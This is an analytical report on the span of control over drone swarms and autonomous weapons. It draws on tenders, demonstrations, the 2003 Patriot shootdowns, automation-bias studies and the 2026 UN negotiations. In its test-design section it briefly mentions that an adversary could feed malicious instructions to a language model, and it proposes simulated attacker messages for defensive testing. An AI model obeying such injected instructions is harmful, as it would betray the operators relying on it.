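Rana (2026), in *Post-Sindoor, DRDO eyes jam-proof desi swarm with 50 drones, one operator*, describes a tender from India's Defence Research and Development Organisation for a swarm of at least 50 drones controlled by one operator. At least 49 of them fly in a seven-by-seven grid, and a master drone coordinates them on commands from a ground station. The drones must fly no more than 50 centimetres apart, hold their positions to within 5 centimetres even in winds of 20 metres per second, and correct any error within about half a second.

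No operator could make these corrections, so the software must make them all. The operator steers the formation as a single object and changes its shape when needed. If each drone is half a metre wide, the whole grid is about 6.5 metres across. The operator therefore always has one place to think about, rather than the 50 they would have if 50 drones were searching 50 streets. In Lewis's terms, the operator's effort stays constant however many drones fly in the grid, as long as nothing goes wrong.

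A faulty drone that drifts half a metre can hit its neighbour, and the debris can hit others, before the operator has understood the first alarm. The operator can't prevent these collisions and can only decide what the surviving drones should do next. If the master drone fails, the operator may be able to direct the survivors only if another drone can take over its role.

The 50-to-1 ratio also leaves out the ground crew, unless the drones leave their container and connect to their chargers automatically. The system must be ready to fly within five minutes of being unpacked, which leaves six seconds per drone if one person prepares them one after another. Each drone must fly for at least 30 minutes and recharge within 15. The tender allows 12 months for a prototype and 24 for the whole project, so the ratio is still a requirement that nobody has yet shown to work.

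### Demonstrations, broadcasts and civil approvals

By 2026, the French company Thales had begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, which is meant to let drones work together under one operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. The Israeli company Aeronautics said it had demonstrated one person controlling several aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. "Several" could mean two aircraft on fixed routes, which an ordinary autopilot can nearly manage, or six that follow moving vehicles, which would be well beyond what operators managed in the tests by Porat and colleagues.

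The largest military figures for drones per operator come from China. In January 2026, Chinese state television said that one soldier had supervised a swarm of more than 200 drones. A broadcast can show that many drones flew, but not how many needed help, how quickly the soldier noticed, or whether anyone else was helping.

| Programme | Vehicles per operator | Status | Task | Evidence about the operator |
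|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVO | Not set in the announcement | Contest unfinished | Direct a mixed fleet | Workload claim without figures |
| Swarm Forge | 4 | Demonstrated | Strike three mock tanks | Short video and company statement |
| Indian tender | 50 | Required | Hold a tight formation | None until a prototype flies |
| Thales | Several | In flight trials | Fly as a group | Report of trials |
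| Aeronautics | Several | Demonstrated | Control several aircraft | Company statement |
| Chinese swarm | More than 200 | Shown on television | Fly as a swarm | Broadcast |

US civil aviation rules for small drones allow a remote pilot to fly one aircraft at a time. Anyone who wants to fly more under those rules first needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration, and has to show that the flights can be carried out safely. The agency judges a particular operation, with its own aircraft and procedures, so its approval doesn't establish a ratio for others.

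### When several vehicles fail together

Software can send the same order to any number of vehicles by adding them to a list. A company can demonstrate this for 20 drones by having all 20 receive an order and carry it out. Showing that a person can supervise them requires a different test, and the result depends heavily on how failures are spread over time.

If each of 20 drones needs one minute of help per hour, at random times, the operator is busy for 20 minutes of the hour. Two or more drones need help at once only about 4 per cent of the time, so the workload would look manageable in a demonstration under these conditions.

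Suppose that a jammer causes all 20 calls at the same moment, and a drone without help can hover for ten minutes before its battery runs out. The drones need the same 20 minutes of help in total, but the operator can rescue only ten of them, and the other ten are lost. Because the work ends after ten minutes, the operator is less busy over the hour than on the good day. The flight that lost half the fleet would get the better average workload score.

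A single order can sometimes solve the problem if all the drones have the same fault and the same remedy. For example, if they have all lost satellite positioning but can return by following landmarks, one command may save the whole group in a minute. This fails if some are jammed, others are low on battery and two have stopped reporting, because the operator first has to find out which drones have which problem. The number of vehicles a person can supervise therefore depends on how many different problems the vehicles can have at once.

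### What an acceptance test would have to include

Another US contest from 2026, DIU's *Suitable Warfighting Adaptive Payloads (SWAP-USV)*, comes closer to testing this. DIU wants uncrewed boats that can each launch and control at least two drones. Each company runs the first test at a site of its choice. In the second, military users operate the system at a government site, with active jamming and several drones tracking manoeuvring targets at the same time. Companies must submit their training course beforehand, so the second test also checks whether people can learn the system from it.

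The contest also scores operator workload, which it defines as the level of manual supervision or intervention required. This measure is useful but incomplete, because an operator who overlooks a stranded drone intervenes less than one who rescues it, and so scores better. To catch this, the test would have to record when each vehicle began to need help and when it received effective help, whether or not the operator touched the controls in between.

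A convincing test of AVO would use soldiers who had no part in developing the software. Each would carry out the same kind of mission with, for example, 3, 6, 12 and 24 vehicles, in varying order so that practice doesn't favour the larger fleets. The testers would set the acceptable standard before the first run, so that they aren't tempted to choose the largest fleet that flew and then call its losses acceptable.

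The testers would then cause faults without warning the operator, first in one vehicle, then the same fault in several, then several different faults at once. They would also cut the link to some vehicles, freeze the display, and ask the operator which ones could still receive orders. This would directly test the guidance on false assumptions of control. Strachan warns in *Team Players* that language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions, so some orders should be ambiguous. He also warns that an enemy could feed such a model malicious instructions, so a few messages in the test should come from a simulated attacker.

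The sensor data must also be realistic. OFFSET used printed tags, so its commanders had few doubtful finds to judge. A test for AVO would need to include civilian vehicles, decoys and poor images, and measure how often the operator approved a wrong proposal or rejected a right one. Some runs should last a full shift and include long quiet periods, since Hart's participants were distracted for most of a mission in which they had little to do.

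The testers would also have to count everyone who helps, such as an engineer who restarts the software or a colleague who interprets the video, even if only one person gives orders. AI Spectrum India reports that the AVO guidance calls for detailed logs of commands for later review, which may make it easier to reconstruct who did what.

A handful of successful flights would not be enough, because even after 30 runs without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 clean runs. Simulation can supply many of them cheaply, provided enough live flights confirm that the simulated faults resemble real ones.

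The outcome would be a longer claim than "one operator, many vehicles". For example, it might be that a soldier with one week of training can supervise eight drones searching a village while one colleague watches video. If three drones fail together, each gets help within two minutes in 95 per cent of runs. A commander could use that claim to decide how many operators to send. It would also be clear which part to retest when the drones, the task or the jamming changes.

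## Judging each strike: Patriot in 2003 and the supervision of many weapons

An operator who approves a wrong strike in a test destroys only a mock target, but such mistakes in combat can kill friendly forces. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, units operating Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing everyone on board both aircraft.

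Patriot's software classifies whatever its radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it (management by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (management by exception). In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system to explain why the accidents did not surprise him.

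### A Tornado on the way home

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent to an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

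The crew had followed the rules for self-defence. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what a board of inquiry blamed instead:

- The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, and were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and its crew did not know.
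- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of IFF query, which all coalition aircraft were using.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit, so they lacked a wider picture of the air traffic.
- Planners had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account when they set the route for returning aircraft.
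- Instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms.

The crew checked the symbol before they fired, but this added little because the software had already used a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. A single fault on the Tornado therefore caused both the software's error and the crew's failure to catch it. Information from another source, such as what headquarters knew about returning aircraft, would have helped more than checking the same screen again. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the software would have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed the Patriot crew if the symbol had been right.

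### An order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired again. Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion level, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, which steers itself with its own seeker at the end of its flight, found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

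Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not stopped the engagement after the launch, despite having enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts the crew even knew they had hit an aircraft. The new safeguard had also changed the meaning of a familiar order. With the launchers on standby, "ready" had become approval to fire, but the person who gave the order did not treat it that way.

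The Air Force then took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission, so Hawley thinks this decision took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the effect of the restriction was never tested.

### Why Hawley expected the accidents

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s that was meant to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where both friendly and enemy aircraft fly. Early studies that Hawley worked on supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable there, and the Army at first told units not to use it.

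That changed with the Gulf War of 1991, when Patriot used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley writes that the Army came home overconfident and then cut its crews' training and experience. In 1992 he warned of the consequences in an unpublished paper. Twelve years later, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

In 2004 the general in charge of air defence asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hart's bored operators at MIT also had difficulty staying alert. Hawley concludes that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. How the Army bought and developed the system may also matter. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four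 cases to support a theory that flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents.

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the invasion, two of which hit friendly aircraft. The Army has since accepted that the system can be wrong, and crews now learn how to question its classifications. But in 2017 Hawley still found training too short, and crews made similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script. He accepts automatic fire in some situations, such as a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which would overwhelm a crew that insisted on checking every target.

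### What carries over to drones

Neither accident happened because a crew had too many weapons to supervise. The Tornado's Patriot crew had one suspicious track and fired at it. The shootdowns are therefore evidence about trust, training and missing information, and don't help determine a span of control.

A Patriot battery also differs from a group of drones. It defends a place, and a fast target may reach it within a minute. An attack drone can often circle while its operator looks again, though this uses some of its charge. But a drone attacks objects on the ground, where civilians live and drive, and its software has to tell a military truck from a civilian one. The Patriot crew saw a symbol, while a drone's operator may see a picture and so has a better chance of noticing a software error if there is time to study the picture. An operator supervising many drones could face a decision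 like the Patriot crew's repeatedly within an hour, about objects in different places.

### When the computer recommends the wrong missile

*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* reports a test of whether the computer should give operators a recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain ran it before building their full simulator for the Tomahawk missile. They gave 64 engineering students a printed table of missiles and targets. When an urgent target appeared, the students chose which missile to redirect to it.

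Each student did this twice, once with the table alone and once with symbols that ranked three candidate missiles. Half of them also had intelligence information that the computer could not include in its calculation, so its first choice was wrong. All had about an hour and a half of training and had passed a quiz on reading the table.

Students decided significantly faster with the recommendations (p < 0.001), but overall they were not significantly more accurate (p = 0.222). Those given a wrong recommendation made more mistakes than those given a correct one (p = 0.024) but took no longer to decide, so an observer could not have told the bad decisions from the good ones by timing them.

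Cummings and Guerlain suggest automation bias as an explanation but warn that their test does not establish cause and effect. The students with the wrong recommendation had to weigh the intelligence against it, which may have made their problem harder even without automation bias. A pilot study they cite, by Sarter and Schroeder, deals with this objection better because it included pilots who got no advice. Pilots who got accurate advice about ice on the aircraft did better than those who got none, and pilots who got wrong advice did worse.

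Experience may not remove automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from the Washington research centre CSET, examines the design of Airbus and Boeing aircraft and concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots.

In their next prototype, Cummings and Guerlain had the software work out which missiles could reach the target in time but removed the ranking, so the operator had to choose. A similar display for drones might show the picture, the time and any people nearby without recommending a strike. The operator would need longer for each decision, which would limit how many drones one person could supervise.

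### 120 requests an hour

The effect on span of control is a matter of arithmetic. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose one operator supervises 40 armed drones under management by consent, and each drone sends three strike requests an hour for approval. The operator gets 120 requests an hour, which leaves 30 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 45 seconds, an operator who does nothing else can handle only 80 requests an hour, enough for 26 drones.

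With 40 drones, a queue builds from the start. After an hour, 40 requests are waiting, and the newest won't be checked for another half hour. By then the target may have driven away, or a family may have parked next to it. The operator can keep up only by cutting each check to 30 seconds, or by approving or refusing a third of the requests without checking them.

Even 26 drones are too many for one operator, because requests arrive unevenly. The table shows the average wait if requests arrive at random, each check takes exactly 45 seconds, and every request stays in the queue until the operator reaches it.

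| Drones | Requests an hour | Share of the operator's time | Average wait before the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 38% | 14 seconds |
| 18 | 54 | 68% | 47 seconds |
| 22 | 66 | 83% | 1 minute 46 seconds |
| 26 | 78 | 98% | About 15 minutes |
| 40 | 120 | 150% | Grows without limit |

Going from 18 to 26 drones increases the number of requests by less than half but makes the average wait almost 19 times as long. The 70 per cent rule of thumb would limit one operator to 18 drones. Two operators who shared the 40 drones equally would each be busy 75 per cent of the time, which is still slightly too much.

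Real requests would cluster more than random ones, because drones in the same area detect the same things. If a convoy comes out of a wood, 12 drones might send strike requests at once. If the convoy stays in view for three minutes, the operator can check four requests properly or look at all 12 for 15 seconds each. Several requests may also concern the same truck, and working that out takes time.

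Shortening each check lets an operator supervise more drones, but wrong strikes can increase much faster than the size of the fleet. Suppose one request in 20 is for a wrong target, and an operator catches nine out of ten of these with a 45-second check but only six out of ten with a 30-second check. With 26 drones and 45-second checks, about four wrong requests arrive each hour, and the operator approves one roughly every two and a half hours. With 40 drones and 30-second checks, six arrive each hour and the operator approves more than two. The fleet is about one and a half times as large but makes about six times as many wrong strikes.

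Because 19 out of 20 requests are right, an operator who approved everything would usually see good results and might take them as proof that the software can be trusted.

Forty-five seconds is also not enough in every case. The Patriot crew had about a minute for a single track and still made the wrong decision, because nothing on their screen could have shown them the error. If a drone operator has to call another unit to find out whether friendly troops are in a village, a proper check may take several minutes. At three minutes a check, one person can handle 20 requests an hour, which is enough for six drones.

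### Approving a strike, a group or an area

An operator can save time by approving more than one strike at once. This moves some of the judgment from the person to the software.

| The operator approves | The person judges | The software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Each strike | Whether this object is a lawful target now, and who is near it | The route and perhaps the final steering |
| A group of targets | Whether a particular formation is a lawful target, and what attacking it would do to its surroundings | Which drone attacks which member, and in what order |
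| An area and time window | Which kinds of object may be attacked, where and for how long, and which civilians are likely to be there | Whether each object fits the description, and when to attack it |

If an operator approves each strike on a column of six military trucks separately, six checks of 45 seconds take four and a half minutes. If the operator approves the column as a group, one careful 90-second check may be enough, but the software then has to recognise the same six trucks a few minutes later. If an ambulance has since joined the column, the operator's approval doesn't cover it, but the software may not distinguish it from the trucks.

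With an area and time window, the operator might approve attacks on any military truck along 5 kilometres of road for the next half hour. This takes the same effort for 5 drones as for 50, and the drones can continue without a radio link. But nobody checks the individual trucks. Suppose 200 civilian trucks use the road in that half hour, and the software mistakes one in a hundred for a military truck. With enough drones, it would attack about two civilian trucks. Halving the time window or choosing a road with half the traffic would halve the expected number of mistakes. A limit of three strikes would cap the harm even if the software were much less accurate than expected.

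Patriot's automatic mode works much like the third kind of approval. The crew chooses a mode for a class of targets, and the software determines whether a track belongs to that class.

The distinction between a group and a class also matters in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the chair explained that a "specific group of targets" is one chosen by the people planning or carrying out an attack, such as a particular formation. According to the United Nations transcript, a system counts as a lethal autonomous weapon if people specify only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack. The column of trucks would be a specific group, while "any military truck on this road" would be a category.

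Most Ukrainian companies that sell software for group attacks say that a person approves each target, but customers with growing fleets will have more targets to approve, which gives them a reason to approve groups or areas instead.

### Who has to judge, and when

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not require a person to approve every strike, and it did not specify how many weapons one operator could supervise. It classed a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacked only individual targets or specific groups that an operator had selected. Weapons that select their own targets generally needed a review by senior officials before development and again before use. Exceptions included supervised systems that defend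 bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks. A weapon also had to complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, or else stop or request further instructions.

Much depends on what "appropriate" means in practice. Hawley writes that US air-defence units had worked for about 20 years under a similar requirement, called positive human control, which nobody had clearly defined. In his experience it had little effect, and people treated it as met if somebody was sitting at the console.

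Several governments argue that a person can exercise judgment before an attack without supervising every part of it. Their delegates set out the case at the talks in Geneva, as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records:

- Singapore pointed to air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and a person can hardly intervene in a meaningful way. It opposed a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation.
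- Israel said that people can exercise judgment through the design of a weapon, the limits of its mission and the decision to activate it.
- The United Kingdom warned that looking only at one moment of responsibility could miss other controls over the weapon and the people who use it.
- Canada described control as direct or indirect, and as something that people can exercise before an attack or during it.

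This position has merit, because a commander who spends an hour studying a road, its traffic and the reliability of the software may make a better decision than an operator who gets 30 seconds for each truck. Approving each strike separately can be a formality, and it probably becomes one when a single person supervises so many weapons that there is too little time to judge each strike.

But the commander's judgment can go out of date. A road that was empty at noon may be full of refugees an hour later. In the same discussion, Bangladesh's delegate warned against human involvement becoming remote or procedural, and asked for judgment that considers the actual circumstances of an attack. So the disagreement is partly about how much can change between the decision and the strike. A commander may be able to predict the next ten minutes quite well in an air battle over open sea, but this is much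 harder in a town.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the laws of war, doesn't ask for a person to approve each strike either. Its delegate told the Geneva meeting that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. The ICRC wants to ensure such control over effects by limiting what autonomous weapons may attack.

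The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two main rules. The first is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of attacks on civilians, or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, criminals and terrorists would get hold of them.

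The second rule would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus is a military target while it carries troops but not once it returns to normal service. If it returns to service after a person has approved the attack, software that recognises the bus will still find it. A tank remains a military object, so an earlier approval is less likely to go out of date.

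These rules would allow an operator to approve an area and time window for attacks on tanks, but not for attacks on soldiers or on trucks in general. Software could still misclassify a tractor as a tank, and the Patriot software misclassified an aircraft as a missile even though missiles are plainly military. The restriction therefore reduces mistakes caused by a change in how a target is used more than it reduces mistakes in recognising the target.

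### What the UN drafts limit

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Calls there for limits on scale go back to at least 2023, when the expert group's report asked states to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

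The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the GGE on LAWS, went further. It called for states to limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a system can undertake by itself. It also said they should be able to deactivate a weapon in time and should reduce automation bias as far as possible. The draft gave no figures for these limits and did not mention how many weapons one person may supervise.

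Negotiators then dropped the number of engagements from the text. When the group met again at the end of August 2026, the ICRC and several states asked for it to be restored because they thought it gave practical guidance on scale. The ICRC's delegate also pointed out that the measures prescribed no maximum area or time. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep other safeguards in the draft, including an assurance that only a human can change a system's targets.

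The group adopted its final report by consensus in September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it, and the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. An operator would need these properties, among others, to judge in advance what a group of weapons will do. Turkey stated for the record that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct human control.

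Governments also disagreed about whether to negotiate new binding rules. Russia and the United States opposed them and argued that existing law was enough, Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March. According to the record of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. Austria's delegate wanted negotiations on a treaty and complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

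On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to develop rules within two years but left open whether the rules will be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The Associated Press was more pessimistic, reporting in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that the effort had run aground. Both descriptions are defensible, since governments agreed on a timeline but not on the kind of agreement to produce.

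Even if negotiators restore the limit on engagements, it may do little to restrict what one person supervises, because the December draft applied it to the weapon system. If each drone counts as a system and may strike once, an operator with 40 drones can still be responsible for 40 strikes in a few minutes. If the whole group counts as one system, the same operator could run several groups. A limit per operator would have to state how many strikes one person may approve in a given time, so negotiators would first have to agree on how long a proper check takes.
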